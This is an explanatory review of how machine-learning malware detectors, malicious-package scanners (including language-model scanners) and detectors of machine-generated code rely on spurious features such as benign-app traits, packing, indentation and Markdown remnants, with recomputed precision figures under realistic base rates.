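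*On Benign Features in Malware Detection* (Cao, Badihi and colleagues, 2020) studied Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector from 2014. Drebin records which of a very large set of features an app contains, such as permissions, calls to the operating system and web addresses. A linear model then adds up the weights of the features present. Cao and colleagues trained it on 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 9,426 from the following two years, with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. Its precision was 99% and its recall was 94%.

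Many of its verdicts depended on features of benign apps. Of the 200 most common features in the training data, 59 were more common in benign apps, almost half of them by 30 to 50 percentage points. The 59 included debug logging, notifications and functions that save users from having to log in again. Cao and colleagues point out that malware authors have little reason to write any of these. They don't need to improve the app or please its users, and those who steal passwords may even want users to enter them again. The function for staying logged in appeared in 50% of benign apps and 2% of malicious ones, and had the twelfth-strongest benign weight in the model.

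App size may explain some of the gap, as length may in the vulnerability datasets. The benign apps averaged 9 to 13 megabytes, depending on the year, and the malicious ones 3 to 5.

A malicious app can contain such a feature and still do harm. Cao and colleagues found that adding the log-in feature alone changed the verdict for 127 of the 4,404 malicious apps that Drebin had caught, or about 3%. When they combined each malicious app with a randomly chosen benign one, recall fell from 94% to 67%. They then scaled down every feature that was more common in benign apps than in malicious ones, in proportion to the difference. The adjusted model's recall was 93% on unmodified apps and 88% on the combined ones.

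Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, found an even simpler sign that an app is benign. They collected malicious and benign apps from several years and looked for the single most informative feature. For 2019, it was an ordinary call that gives an app access to system services, present in 97.7% of benign apps and 17.3% of malicious ones. A model given only this feature had an F1 of 0.795, compared with 0.979 for the full detector, which used 1.2 million features. The one-feature model's recall was 82.7%, the same as the share of malicious apps without the call, because it flagged every app that lacked it.

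The same feature gave an F1 of zero on an earlier collection of apps, from 2017. In that collection, 75.1% of the malicious apps contained the call, and benign apps outnumbered malicious ones by 17 to 1. Even the apps without the call were mostly benign, so the model flagged nothing.

A malware family called jiagu probably explains much of the difference. It made up 79% of the malicious apps in the 2019 collection and 28% in 2017. Jiagu is also the name of a Chinese service that packs Android apps, compressing or encrypting their code until they run. Packing hides the calls an app makes, so if the label mostly marks apps that used this service, the missing call would be another trace of obfuscation. Daoudi and colleagues treat jiagu as a malware family and don't discuss this possibility.

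They also found that, in every collection, at least 89% of Drebin's features were names of app components or network addresses. Developers choose these freely, and a name that identifies malware in one collection may not occur in the next.

### Compiled programs

Classifiers for compiled programs, which receive bytes instead of source text, make similar errors. Packing is the usual form of obfuscation for these programs, and it is common in both malicious and benign files. *An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification* (2022) cites a survey of three million files from 2014 in which 58% of the malicious and 54% of the benign files were packed. The proportions in training data can be very different. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) warns that a model can easily learn to equate packing with malice, because most of the packed files in its training data were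 malicious.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, tested what happens as a training set becomes more balanced. They built six sets of 8,792 Windows programs. Half of each set was packed malware. The benign half ranged across the six sets from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. For each set, they trained a neural network five times and identified the features that mattered most with TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a classifier.

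When the benign programs were all unpacked, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text `QQSV`. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The letters are four routine machine instructions read as text. A common compiler produces these instructions, and packing makes them disappear.

Adding packed benign programs weakened this shortcut, but the network learned another. Its top features then came mostly from digital certificates, which publishers use to sign their software. In one run, with 40% of the benign programs packed, a byte pattern from these certificates appeared in 63% of the benign programs and 4% of the malicious ones. Certificates remained important even when every program was packed. A certificate is some evidence of where a program comes from, but this classifier only detected certain bytes and could not check whether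 the signature was valid.

Mohammed and Zhang report similar results for gradient boosting. This comparison is better supported for the other five training sets than for the first, where the two models' published importance scores are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. None of the sets contained unpacked malware, and the finding that most top features were unrelated to behavior depends on how the researchers interpreted each feature.

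Some networks receive the whole file as raw bytes, so they can use parts of it that never run. One example is the unused space that the compiler leaves between the sections of a Windows program, because sections have to start at fixed intervals. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza et al., 2025) measures how much two such networks, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on these parts. The paper uses integrated gradients, an attribution method that starts from an empty input, moves toward the real file in small steps and adds up how strongly each byte affects the output along the way. It then calculates what share of the total falls on each part of the file.

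| Network and files | Program code | Unused space | Header kept for old systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN, benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

In every row, the code received the largest share. But for benign files, BBDNN gave the unused space almost as much weight as the code. The measurement covered 210 malicious and 210 benign files, and all the benign ones came from a fresh installation of Windows 11. Because one company built them, they may have similar gaps, and the share for benign software in general could then be quite different. Both networks also cut off long files, BBDNN after 100 kilobytes, so the measurement leaves out much of the code in larger programs. Perasso and colleagues did not test whether changing the unused space would change a verdict.

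## Malicious packages: imports and calls that ordinary software shares

Packages in PyPI and npm mostly contain readable source code, so a scanner can record which libraries a package imports and which functions it calls. These features are related to the package's behavior, unlike the unused space in a compiled file. But a package that backs up a folder reads files and contacts a server, as a password stealer does.

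Many scanners concentrate on code that runs during installation. Installing a Python package from source runs its `setup.py` file, and npm runs any commands that a package's `package.json` file lists under names such as `preinstall`. These install scripts suit attackers because they run before the developer has used the package. Ordinary packages use the same mechanism to compile code, download a file that matches the operating system or write settings to disk.

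### A detector with 141 features

Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages*, describe a detector for both Python and JavaScript. Function names differ between the two languages, so the detector has no list of suspicious imports or calls. It uses features that both languages share and computes them in four steps:

1. It splits the source files and install scripts into strings, names, operators and punctuation.
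2. It notes whether the package uses an install script. It also counts web addresses, IP addresses, strings in Base64 (a way of writing any data as plain characters) and matches with a dictionary of suspicious words, such as shell commands and paths to sensitive files.
3. It measures how irregular the strings and names look, because encoded text tends to mix different kinds of characters.
4. It records the size of the code, how often certain symbols occur, and how many files the package has of each of 91 types.

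A gradient boosting model then turns the 141 numbers into a verdict.

For the third step, the detector replaces every character with one of four letters: U for uppercase, L for lowercase, D for a digit and S for a symbol. It then computes the Shannon entropy of the result, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each letter. The word `while` becomes LLLLL and has an entropy of 0. The string `YmFzaA==`, which is Base64 for the command-line program `bash`, becomes ULULLUSS. Its shares are 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, which gives 1.56 bits. But a harmless string can score higher. For example, `Page-404` becomes ULLLSDDD and has an entropy of 1.81 bits. Because the entropy of one string is weak evidence, the model receives the mean, the spread, the upper quartile and the maximum over the whole package.

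Ladisa and colleagues trained their models on 102 malicious npm packages and 92 malicious PyPI packages, plus about nine times as many benign ones from popular projects. They first evaluated the models with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. The model trained on both languages had 97% precision and 64% recall on npm packages, and 87% precision and 56% recall on Python packages. They then ran this model on everything they could collect from ten days of new uploads in the autumn of 2022.

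| New uploads | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,120 | 402 |
| Confirmed malicious | 37 | 17 |
| Precision | 3.3% | 4.2% |

(The paper gives 3.4% and 4.4%, because it divides the confirmed packages by the false alarms and not by all flagged packages.)

Precision fell partly because malicious packages are much rarer among new uploads than in the training data. The cross-validation results imply false positive rates of about 0.2% on npm and 0.9% on PyPI. If those rates had held, precision would still have dropped to about 60% on npm and 9% on PyPI. But the rates rose to 9.3% on npm and 2.0% on PyPI, so the new packages must have differed from the benign packages in the training data.

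Ladisa and colleagues found that most false alarms were tiny packages, often just an install file, that did something like print "hello world" or add two numbers. They suggest that people upload such packages to reserve a name or to try out the registry. The popular projects in the training data would have included very few of these. Documentation was another sign that a package was harmless. Of the npm packages that the detector passed, 82% contained a Markdown file, the usual format for a project description, compared with 25% of the confirmed malicious ones. A missing Markdown file works like the missing print call in the naive Bayes example.

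### Learning a vocabulary

Other detectors use the words in the code as features. Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages*, collect the lines of a package that call listed sensitive functions, the contents of `setup.py`, and any code with a suspicious web address, then split this text into tokens. Their classifiers use these tokens and seven other features, such as whether the author's email address is valid and whether the package states the same license everywhere.

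The training data were 138 malicious packages and 5,193 popular ones. With the tokens alone, the best classifier reached an F1 of 0.79 on the malicious class. The other seven features alone gave 0.68, and everything together gave 0.88. (The paper's headline figure of 0.94 is macro F1, which includes the benign class.)

The classifier's most useful tokens included `getattr`, `connect`, `open` and `read`. Python programmers use `open` whenever they need a file, so the word probably doesn't indicate malice by itself. The classifier wrongly flagged three popular packages, including `cookies`, which used `getattr` and `open` and had an unknown license.

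Samaana and colleagues also tested the classifier on 397 randomly chosen PyPI packages and 143 new malicious ones. It flagged none of the random packages and caught 105 of the malicious ones. This is a good result, but 397 packages are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. Zero errors would not be surprising even if the true rate were 0.75%, which would mean 150 false alarms a week at 20,000 weekly releases.

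### Why most alarms are false

Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI holds 73 benign packages for every malicious one. They compare its 717,280 packages with the slightly more than 10,000 in a public collection of PyPI malware. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and scans 74,000 packages in this ratio:

- Of 1,000 malicious packages, it flags 950.
- Of 73,000 benign packages, it flags 3,650.

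Precision is 950/4,600, or 21%. The same detector would have a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign packages. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14% to reach 90% precision with 73 benign packages for every malicious one.

Malware is even rarer among new uploads. PyPI's administrators told Vu and colleagues in 2022 that they removed about 20 malicious packages a week out of about 20,000 releases, or one in 1,000. Ladisa and colleagues found about the same share that autumn. At that rate, the detector in the example would find 19 malicious packages a week and raise 999 false alarms, for a precision of 1.9%.

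PyPI's own pilot scanner, which ran from 2020 to 2022, was much less accurate than this imaginary detector. It applied four rules to `setup.py`, each a set of text patterns for suspicious imports and calls. Vu and colleagues tested the rules on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random, both on `setup.py` alone and on all the Python files in each package.

| Packages with at least one alert | `setup.py` only | All Python files |
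|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58.9% | 85.7% |
| Popular | 33.2% | 94.2% |
| Random | 14.9% | 67.8% |

With all files included, the rules flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Popular packages contain far more code, so a pattern has more places to match.

If new releases resemble the random packages, the pilot would have caught about 12 of the 20 malicious packages each week and raised nearly 3,000 false alarms. At one minute each, reviewing the false alarms would take about 50 hours. The administrators had 20 minutes, just enough to review the 20 malicious packages alone.

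Requiring several alerts before flagging a package would not have made the pilot successful, because no malicious package had more than three alerts in its `setup.py`, while one benign package had 45. Contacting a server during installation was at least some evidence of malice, since alerts for network access made up a larger share of the alerts in malicious packages than in the other two groups. Starting another program was almost no evidence, because the two rules for it matched about equally often in all three groups.

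### Eleven npm detectors compared

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, describe the problem as a gap between capability and intent. The JavaScript function `child_process.exec` runs a command. Build scripts and backdoors both need it, and the call looks the same in both. Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign packages. The table shows six of the detectors, and its last column applies each one's error rates to a registry with 73 benign packages per malicious one.

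| Detector | Main basis for a verdict | Precision | Recall | Precision at 73 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running code | Any of 56 sensitive functions | 50% | 99% | 1.6% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 50% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Ladisa and colleagues | Text and file statistics | 94% | 84% | 21% |
| GuardDog | Data flow and install scripts | 97% | 90% | 33% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with reports on known malware | 98% | 94% | 46% |
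| GENIE | Data flow under strict conditions | 99.8% | 46% | 87% |

Packj flags a package for what it could do, and it flagged 86% of the benign packages. OSSGadget also flags text that never runs. Many of its false alarms came from `curl` and `wget`, the names of two download programs, in documentation and comments.

GENIE has the opposite problem and missed more than half of the malicious packages. One of its rules requires at least three kinds of system information to flow into the same web request, which ordinary software rarely does, but much malware doesn't do it either. GuardDog falls in between because it traces whether sensitive data reach the network and has a list of install scripts known to be legitimate. Its high precision still drops to 33% at a realistic ratio. GuardDog may also have had a small advantage in this test, since the experts who checked the labels used it and OSSGadget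 to locate the code they reviewed.

Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded packages as their benign set and argue that this makes the precision figures conservative, because popular packages trigger more false alarms. That was true of PyPI's rules but not of the detector by Ladisa and colleagues, whose false alarms on new uploads came mainly from tiny packages that hardly anyone would download. The 21% precision in the table is therefore probably too high for that detector.

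Two of the features that this detector counts as signs of malware, suspicious words and Base64 strings, were more frequent in the benign packages than in the malicious ones. The likely reason is a difference in size, as in the vulnerability datasets.

An install script is much stronger evidence than a suspicious word. Guo and colleagues found that 72% of the malicious packages abused one, and they cite research in which only 2.2% of npm packages had one. The ratio is about 33, higher than for any feature in the naive Bayes example. Even so, if there are 73 benign packages for every malicious one, a package with an install script has only a 31% chance of being malicious. If one package in 1,000 is malicious, the chance is 3%. Benign packages with install scripts include widely used tools such as `husky` and `prisma`. The rest of the code doesn't always provide more evidence, because in 21%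 of the malicious packages the whole attack was in the install commands.

Combinations of features are more informative than single features. Reading a computer's name with `os.hostname()` can be harmless, but reading the name, packing it into a message and sending it to a server is more suspicious. One version of the detector by Ladisa and colleagues caught 79.3% of packages that both collected and sent data, up from 3.2% without the combination.

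Keyword features also become less useful as malware changes. The same version caught 87% of the malicious packages published in 2021 and 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler over those two years. Its average number of sensitive calls fell from 12.5 to 6.8, and fewer packages encoded their contents. A short script with one ordinary command contains very few of the features that such a detector counts. In the whole collection, 80% of malicious packages used no evasion technique. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm's not scanning packages before publication.

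### MalGuard

*MalGuard* selects its keyword features automatically. For each malicious package in the training data, it builds a graph that links each function to the functions it calls, and measures how central each function is. The simplest of its four measures divides the number of a function's links by the number of other functions in the graph, so a function with links to 3 of 20 others scores 0.15. MalGuard averages these scores over all malicious packages and keeps the 500 functions with the highest averages. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, then removes functions with no plausible malicious use, such as `print`, `int` and `range`, which leaves between 135 and 294 functions, depending on the measure. A conventional classifier uses the remaining functions' scores in each new package to judge whether the package is malicious.

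The graph is meant to distinguish a package built around a sensitive function from one that merely uses it. The paper describes a harmless package, GACF, that starts other programs, creates folders and reads system settings. GuardDog flagged it, but MalGuard did not, because the function for starting programs was the only sensitive function that was central.

The graph's overall contribution is doubtful. Malicious Python packages are often so short that their calls have no links to each other and would all score zero. MalGuard therefore adds 1 to every score, which turns the features of such a package into little more than a list of the functions it uses. In one of the paper's tests, replacing every nonzero score with 1 reduced F1 only slightly. The paper presents this result as robustness, but the result also suggests that the classifier depends mainly on which functions are present, as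 a simpler keyword detector would.

Dropping `print` and similar functions had mixed effects. With a random forest classifier, F1 fell from 99.0% to 98.2% under one centrality measure and rose from 95.3% to 99.0% under another. These functions were not essential for a high score, even though `print` ranked among the ten most central functions in benign packages and appeared in no top-ten list for malicious ones.

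The robustness test closest to a real attack added source files from benign packages to the malicious ones. The researchers then rebuilt the features and retrained four classifiers on the altered packages. The lowest F1 among the four was 91.1%, and it stayed above 84% when the researchers added more files. Because the classifiers were retrained, the test shows that a detector can learn to recognize such packages when they are in its training data, but not how well a detector already in use would recognize them.

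MalGuard's field test was more encouraging. It produced 31 false alarms among more than 64,000 new PyPI packages, a false positive rate of about 0.05%, compared with 2.0% for the detector by Ladisa and colleagues. The registry's administrators had called even 0.01% too high, but an outside research team can manage six false alarms a week. This accuracy may not last. When the researchers trained conventional classifiers, without the graph, on malware from 2021 and 2022, the gradient boosting model detected 80% of malware from the same period and 53% of malware from 2024.

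### Thirteen language models

A language model could in principle detect malicious packages better than a list of functions can, because it can work out what a program does with the file it downloads. Ryan and colleagues gave two tasks to 13 models, ranging from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

In the first task, the models had to decide whether a Python file was malicious. Ryan and colleagues prompted them in five ways: a plain question, a question with worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, a request to explore several lines of reasoning, and a majority vote over several answers. They tested each at up to three settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

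The models rarely missed malware. Recall was below 0.5 in only 1.6% of the configurations, while precision was below 0.5 in 51%. Averaged over all configurations, F1 ranged from 0.40 for the small Gemma model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1, with Llama 3.3 second at 0.70. With the majority vote, Qwen 3 Coder scored 0 at the lowest temperature and 1.0 at the highest.

The paper states that a model that flags every file would have an F1 of 0.14. The correct figure is 0.18, because 10 of the 103 files are malicious, which gives a precision of 10/103 and a recall of 1. The prompt with worked examples looks even worse against this higher baseline. With that prompt, 11 of the 13 models scored between 0.14 and 0.22, about as well as flagging every file or slightly worse.

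Over-flagging was common among these models, but GPT-4.1 was the exception throughout. It made no mistakes in eight of its ten configurations and one mistake in each of the other two, where it scored 0.95.

The test was too small to show that GPT-4.1 would be accurate enough for a registry. A model with a true false positive rate of 3% could classify all 93 benign files correctly. At 73 benign packages to one malicious, that rate would produce about 2,200 false alarms per 1,000 malicious packages, so even with perfect recall its precision would be about 31%. The benign files also came from unusually short packages. Ryan and colleagues sampled from the 3,700 shortest candidates with at least 20 lines, none longer than 260 lines. This kept the models from using length as a shortcut, because malicious packages are usually short, but it left out larger packages, which are more likely to need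 to use the network, run commands and write files.

The second task used 370 malicious packages and no benign ones. The models had to identify what made each package malicious, choosing from 47 indicators in seven categories. For network operations, recall was 0.88 and precision 0.34, so about two thirds of the reports in this category were wrong. In the other six categories, precision was between 0.71 and 0.94.

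Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models "scan keywords instead of analyzing code". They say a model infers an attack from `requests.get`, a `setup.py` file or a command that writes to a file because malware often contains the same words. For example, models often label a script that downloads a safe program as a "payload dropper", meaning a program that fetches malware. The two indicators that models most often reported wrongly were payload droppers and malicious code that runs during installation.

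Every package in this task was malicious, so the precision of 0.34 for network operations doesn't measure how often models raise false alarms on harmless software. Precision also tends to be lower for rarer categories, and network operations were present in only about 22% of the cases, while running commands or hidden code was present in about 81%. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low precision, though, because the published counts imply that models reported network operations in about half of the cases without any, but reported commands or hidden code in about a quarter of the cases without those.

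It is less certain that keywords caused these errors. Ryan and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of mistakes and did not remove the words from the code to check whether the reports disappeared. Models also missed 97% of dynamic imports, in which a program chooses a library while it runs. This fits the explanation poorly, because Python code for dynamic imports often contains a conspicuous word such as `__import__`. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. In one package, the annotators had labeled a backdoor that was commented out, while the model reported a command that could run.

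### Newer models and changes between versions

Harmless encoded strings still cause false alarms. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `@kittycad/lib`, a harmless npm package with more than 5,000 weekly downloads, which a language model flagged because it contains a piece of its own code in Base64. The paper also cites research in which models consistently flagged an obfuscated string that, once decoded, only displayed "Hello, World!".

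Their own experiments tested three newer models, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 512 npm files of more than 25,000 tokens each. Depending on the model and the scanner built around it, the scanners analyzed only 69% to 86% of these files, mostly because the others were too long. In June 2026, for example, attackers compromised the npm package `ai-sdk-ollama` and hid their code in a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. A scanner that skips a file of that size misses the attack, however well its model understands code. Preprocessing the files raised coverage to at least 98.8% and reduced the share of missed malware by up to 18.6 percentage points. Most of the researchers work for Socket, which sells package scanning. None of the three models was among the strongest available by the end of the year.

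Because network access, file writes and new processes are common in benign software, *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in a package's behavior. It identifies which of the package's functions an application uses, runs them in an isolated environment, and compares the package's behavior with that of an earlier version. If an image-recognition library starts contacting an unfamiliar server, the new connection is better evidence of malice than the presence of networking code.

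Jandali and colleagues tested the system on 100 benign packages and four real attacks. It flagged none of the benign packages and detected malicious behavior in all four attacks. In the litellm attack, the system flagged the compromised version for a program that used litellm's server component, where the malicious code was, but cleared the same version for a program that used only the client functions. A clean verdict therefore applies only to the application analyzed, not to the package as a whole.

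The comparison also requires an earlier version known to be safe. Jandali and colleagues had no such version for DurableTask, another of the four packages, so every network connection counted as new. The system correctly classified the package as malicious, but based this on three network addresses, two of which belonged to the test environment.

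## Machine-generated code and authorship: signals tied to one dataset

Whether a package is malicious depends on what it does. But two people can write programs that behave identically, so a classifier for authorship can only use style, such as names, layout, comments and favorite constructions. A feature that would be spurious in malware detection may therefore be good evidence of authorship. This only holds if the author keeps the habit in other code, and some habits are limited to the occasion on which the code was written.

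### Templates in a programming contest

Researchers first found this problem when studying human authors. They had tested recent attribution methods on entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so a classifier can't succeed by recognizing the problem. Arp and colleagues used the 2017 entries of 204 programmers who had each solved the same eight problems in C++, 1,632 files in total. Most of these programmers saved time by reusing a personal template across files. The templates held a lot of code that programmers included in case they needed it, and their solutions often didn't use it.

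Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code, then ran three experiments with two leading attribution methods.

| Training files | Test files | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | As submitted | Baseline |
| As submitted | Unused code removed | 48% lower for both methods |
| Unused code removed | Unused code removed | 6% and 7% lower |

The second row shows how much both methods depended on the templates. After retraining, they identified programmers nearly as well from the code that performed the task, so that code already contained usable evidence of style.

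A contest template would still help an organizer who wants to know whether two accounts belong to one person, but it would be little use to an investigator trying to identify who wrote a piece of malware, because the malware's author had no reason to include one.

### The data of SemEval-2026 Task 13

Detectors of machine-generated code have a similar problem, and the best evidence comes from a 2026 competition at SemEval, a workshop on language processing. The call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Task 13* from the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives academic integrity, hiring and software security as reasons for the competition. In the main subtask, systems had to label each code snippet as human-written or machine-generated.

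The organizers supplied 500,000 labeled training snippets, all from algorithmic problems; 457,306 (91.5%) were in Python, and the rest were in C++ and Java. The 500,000 test snippets added five languages (JavaScript, C#, PHP, Go and C) and two domains, research code and production code. According to *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, only 28% of the test snippets were in Python, and a third were mixtures of code and text in no identified language. These shares are presumably estimates, because the organizers published the test set without labels or language information.

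*Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, a master's thesis by Khamitov (2026), reports that 77.7% of a released sample of 1,000 labeled test snippets were human-written, compared with 47.7% of the training data. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) gives an average length of 1,421 characters for test snippets and 837 for training snippets. Language, domain, class balance and length all differed between the training and test data, which makes the results realistic but hard to interpret.

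### What detectors pick up

In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on measurements of layout, naming and structure. Its F1 was 0.971 on 100,000 held-out snippets, slightly above the 0.965 of a classifier that used CodeBERT's vectors. They measured each feature's importance by how well splits on it separated the two classes. The most important features were the average number of leading spaces per line, the average number of leading tabs, and the share of blank lines, followed by the depth of the syntax tree.

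Their dataset matches the competition's training and validation data in size and in its large share of Python, so the test snippets probably came from the same source as the training snippets. This matters a great deal for whitespace, because indentation is part of Python's grammar but optional in JavaScript or C#. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) suggest in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that indentation may separate the classes well in Python and poorly in other languages. Many programmers also use automatic formatters, which rewrite the layout no matter who wrote the code.

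Nirob and colleagues conclude that CodeBERT's vectors hold up better than such features when the data change. Their test can't show this if the data didn't change, and Yotkova and colleagues found nearly the opposite. A classifier that used vectors from GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, scored 0.982 on validation data and 0.251 on the competition's labeled sample.

Yotkova and colleagues computed about 30 features and kept two: the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs among the words in those comments. A decision tree using at most two checks on these features had a macro F1 of 0.656 on the official test. A logistic regression trained on the two features plus a count of parsing errors scored 0.648 on validation and 0.639 on the test. The validation score is poor compared with those of encoders, which exceed 0.95, but performance hardly dropped on the test's new languages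 and domains.

Khamitov discarded the code and classified only the comments, using a language model built for ordinary text. This approach scored 0.671 on the labeled sample and 0.638 on the official test, the best result in the thesis. Machine-written comments tended to sound instructional, with phrases such as "This function computes", and this tone carries over from Python to Go much better than indentation does. However, the tone comes from the models that produced this dataset, and a later model or a different prompt could change it.

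Yotkova and colleagues found that about 5,000 of the 500,000 training snippets had the name of the language, such as `python`, alone on a line before the code. Chat models write this word when they format code in Markdown, and whoever collected the output left it in. Starting with a program that labels every snippet human-written, they changed it to label only snippets with such a line machine-generated, which raised macro F1 by 0.05. The share of snippets with Markdown remains also varied by model, from 36% for one to 87% for another.

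Another of their rules flags a snippet if more than 30% of its lines read like ordinary text. On the training data, it caught about 10% of the machine-generated snippets and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human-written ones. Together, the rules raised the decision tree's score from 0.656 to 0.674. Both rules detect careless copying as much as machine authorship. A student who pastes a model's answer into an assignment will usually delete the word `python` because the program would crash with it.

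**Completeness.** Machine-generated snippets in this dataset often break off before the end. Yotkova and colleagues tried two measures of this: parsing errors in the last fifth of the file, and a language model's prediction of whether the last line was complete. With only the two comment features, logistic regression scored 0.632 on the test. Adding the parsing errors gave 0.639 and adding the language model's prediction gave 0.633, so completeness improved the score very little. The snippets may break off because output length was limited when the data were made. Ispas and Nisioi found no machine-generated training snippet longer than about 12,000 characters, while the longest human one had 475,000.

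Machine-generated snippets in the training set averaged 1,053 characters, and human-written ones averaged 600. Ispas and Nisioi noticed that this difference comes from Python. In C++ and Java, the human-written code was longer on average, so a detector that learned from the whole training set to associate longer code with machines would be wrong about two of the three languages.

Yotkova and colleagues found that verbs in variable and function names were either a weak signal or one that fitted only the training data. Adding the average number of decision points per function left the test score at 0.632. Nirob and colleagues included import counts and naming styles, such as `total_price` versus `totalPrice`, but neither ranked among their top four features. They list no feature for print calls, so their ranking gives no evidence about `print`.

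### The scores

Several teams fine-tuned language models. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and Berdichevsky and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter model described in the first section. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) combined two CodeBERT models. The table gives macro F1 on the official test.

| System | Main basis | Test |
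|---|---|---|
| *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* | UniXcoder, trained to rely less on names | 0.845 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues | Large language model | 0.789 |
| Ispas and Nisioi | CodeBERT | 0.737 |
| Skurla and colleagues | Large language model | 0.698 |
| Yotkova and colleagues | Two comment features and rules | 0.674 |
| Khamitov | Comments only | 0.638 |
| Thenmozhi D. and colleagues | Two CodeBERT models | 0.56 |
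| Organizers' baseline | CodeBERT | 0.305 |
| Ispas and Nisioi, baseline | Counts of short character sequences | 0.266 |

A score of 0.737 was enough for sixth place among 81 teams, and 0.698 for tenth. Berdichevsky and colleagues officially entered a smaller model, which scored 0.730.

The UCSC system fell from 0.993 on validation to 0.845. (Its macro F1 is the safest number to use. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.892, but its per-class figures imply about 0.85. They also imply equal numbers of human and machine snippets, unlike the labeled sample. Its recall of 0.760 on human-written code, quoted in the first section, therefore deserves some caution.)

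The two baselines did worse than answering "human" every time, which gives a macro F1 of 0.44 on the labeled sample. A detector can only score as low as 0.3 by being systematically wrong.

Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a CodeBERT detector with an F1 of 0.9935 on training data. On test data, it had a recall of 0.879 and a precision of 0.221 for machine-generated code. Those numbers fit the labeled sample exactly if the detector flagged 196 of the 223 machine-generated snippets (88%) and 691 of the 777 human-written ones (89%). At those rates, a flag would not help determine whether a machine or a person wrote the code.

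### How much of the fall is due to keywords?

The change in class balance explains very little by itself. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of the snippets in each class would have a macro F1 of 0.99 on balanced data and 0.986 on data that are 77.7% human-written, so the error rates must have risen.

Changing the decision threshold can reverse part of the rise without retraining the detector. Skurla and colleagues' model scored 0.480 with the usual threshold of 0.5, and 0.698 when they flagged only snippets to which the model gave a probability of 1.0. A similar adjustment raised Thenmozhi D. and colleagues' score from 0.47 to 0.56. Khamitov raised the score of a classifier based on syntax trees from 0.31 to 0.55 on the labeled sample, but had chosen the threshold on that same sample, and the classifier scored only 0.467 on the official test.

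The loss that remains after subtracting these gains can't be taken as the share due to keywords, because changing the threshold can also correct errors caused by a spurious feature. Suppose a detector has learned that long snippets are machine-generated. If the test snippets are longer than the training ones, nearly all their scores go up, human and machine alike, and a higher threshold corrects much of the damage. The gains do show that these models could often rank machine-generated snippets above human ones even where their classifications were useless.

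New programming languages account for another part of the increase in errors. In a labeled subset of the test data, Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT model misclassified 20% of the JavaScript snippets and 19% of the C snippets, compared with 14% for C++ and Java, which were in its training data. But even 14% is far above the error rate of about 1% that CodeBERT had on validation data in Khamitov's experiments. The two models were trained differently, and the subset was probably too small for precise rates by language. Still, most of the increase seems to occur in languages the model was trained on, which suggests that the new domains, the longer snippets or the mixed text caused it. On a related dataset, Skurla and colleagues found comparatively good results for C and C#, although neither was in the training data.

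The type of feature made little difference. Khamitov's classifier using short sequences of characters or words fell from 0.970 on validation to 0.300 on the labeled sample. Gradient boosting on syntax-tree features, such as the depth of the tree and the types of its elements, fell from 0.963 to 0.325. It should have fallen much less if keywords were the whole problem. ModernBERT, a text model that received up to 1,024 tokens per snippet, fell from 0.988 to 0.243, so cutting off long snippets doesn't explain the fall either.

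The models that Berdichevsky and colleagues ran without fine-tuning help to show whether the test was simply harder, because they had never been trained on the competition's labels and could not have learned its shortcuts from them. The best of these models scored 0.672 on validation and 0.591 on the test, a loss of 0.08, while the smaller fine-tuned model from the first section lost 0.54. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned model, because a low score has less room to fall. Berdichevsky and colleagues also found that training for more than one pass through the data consistently lowered the test score.

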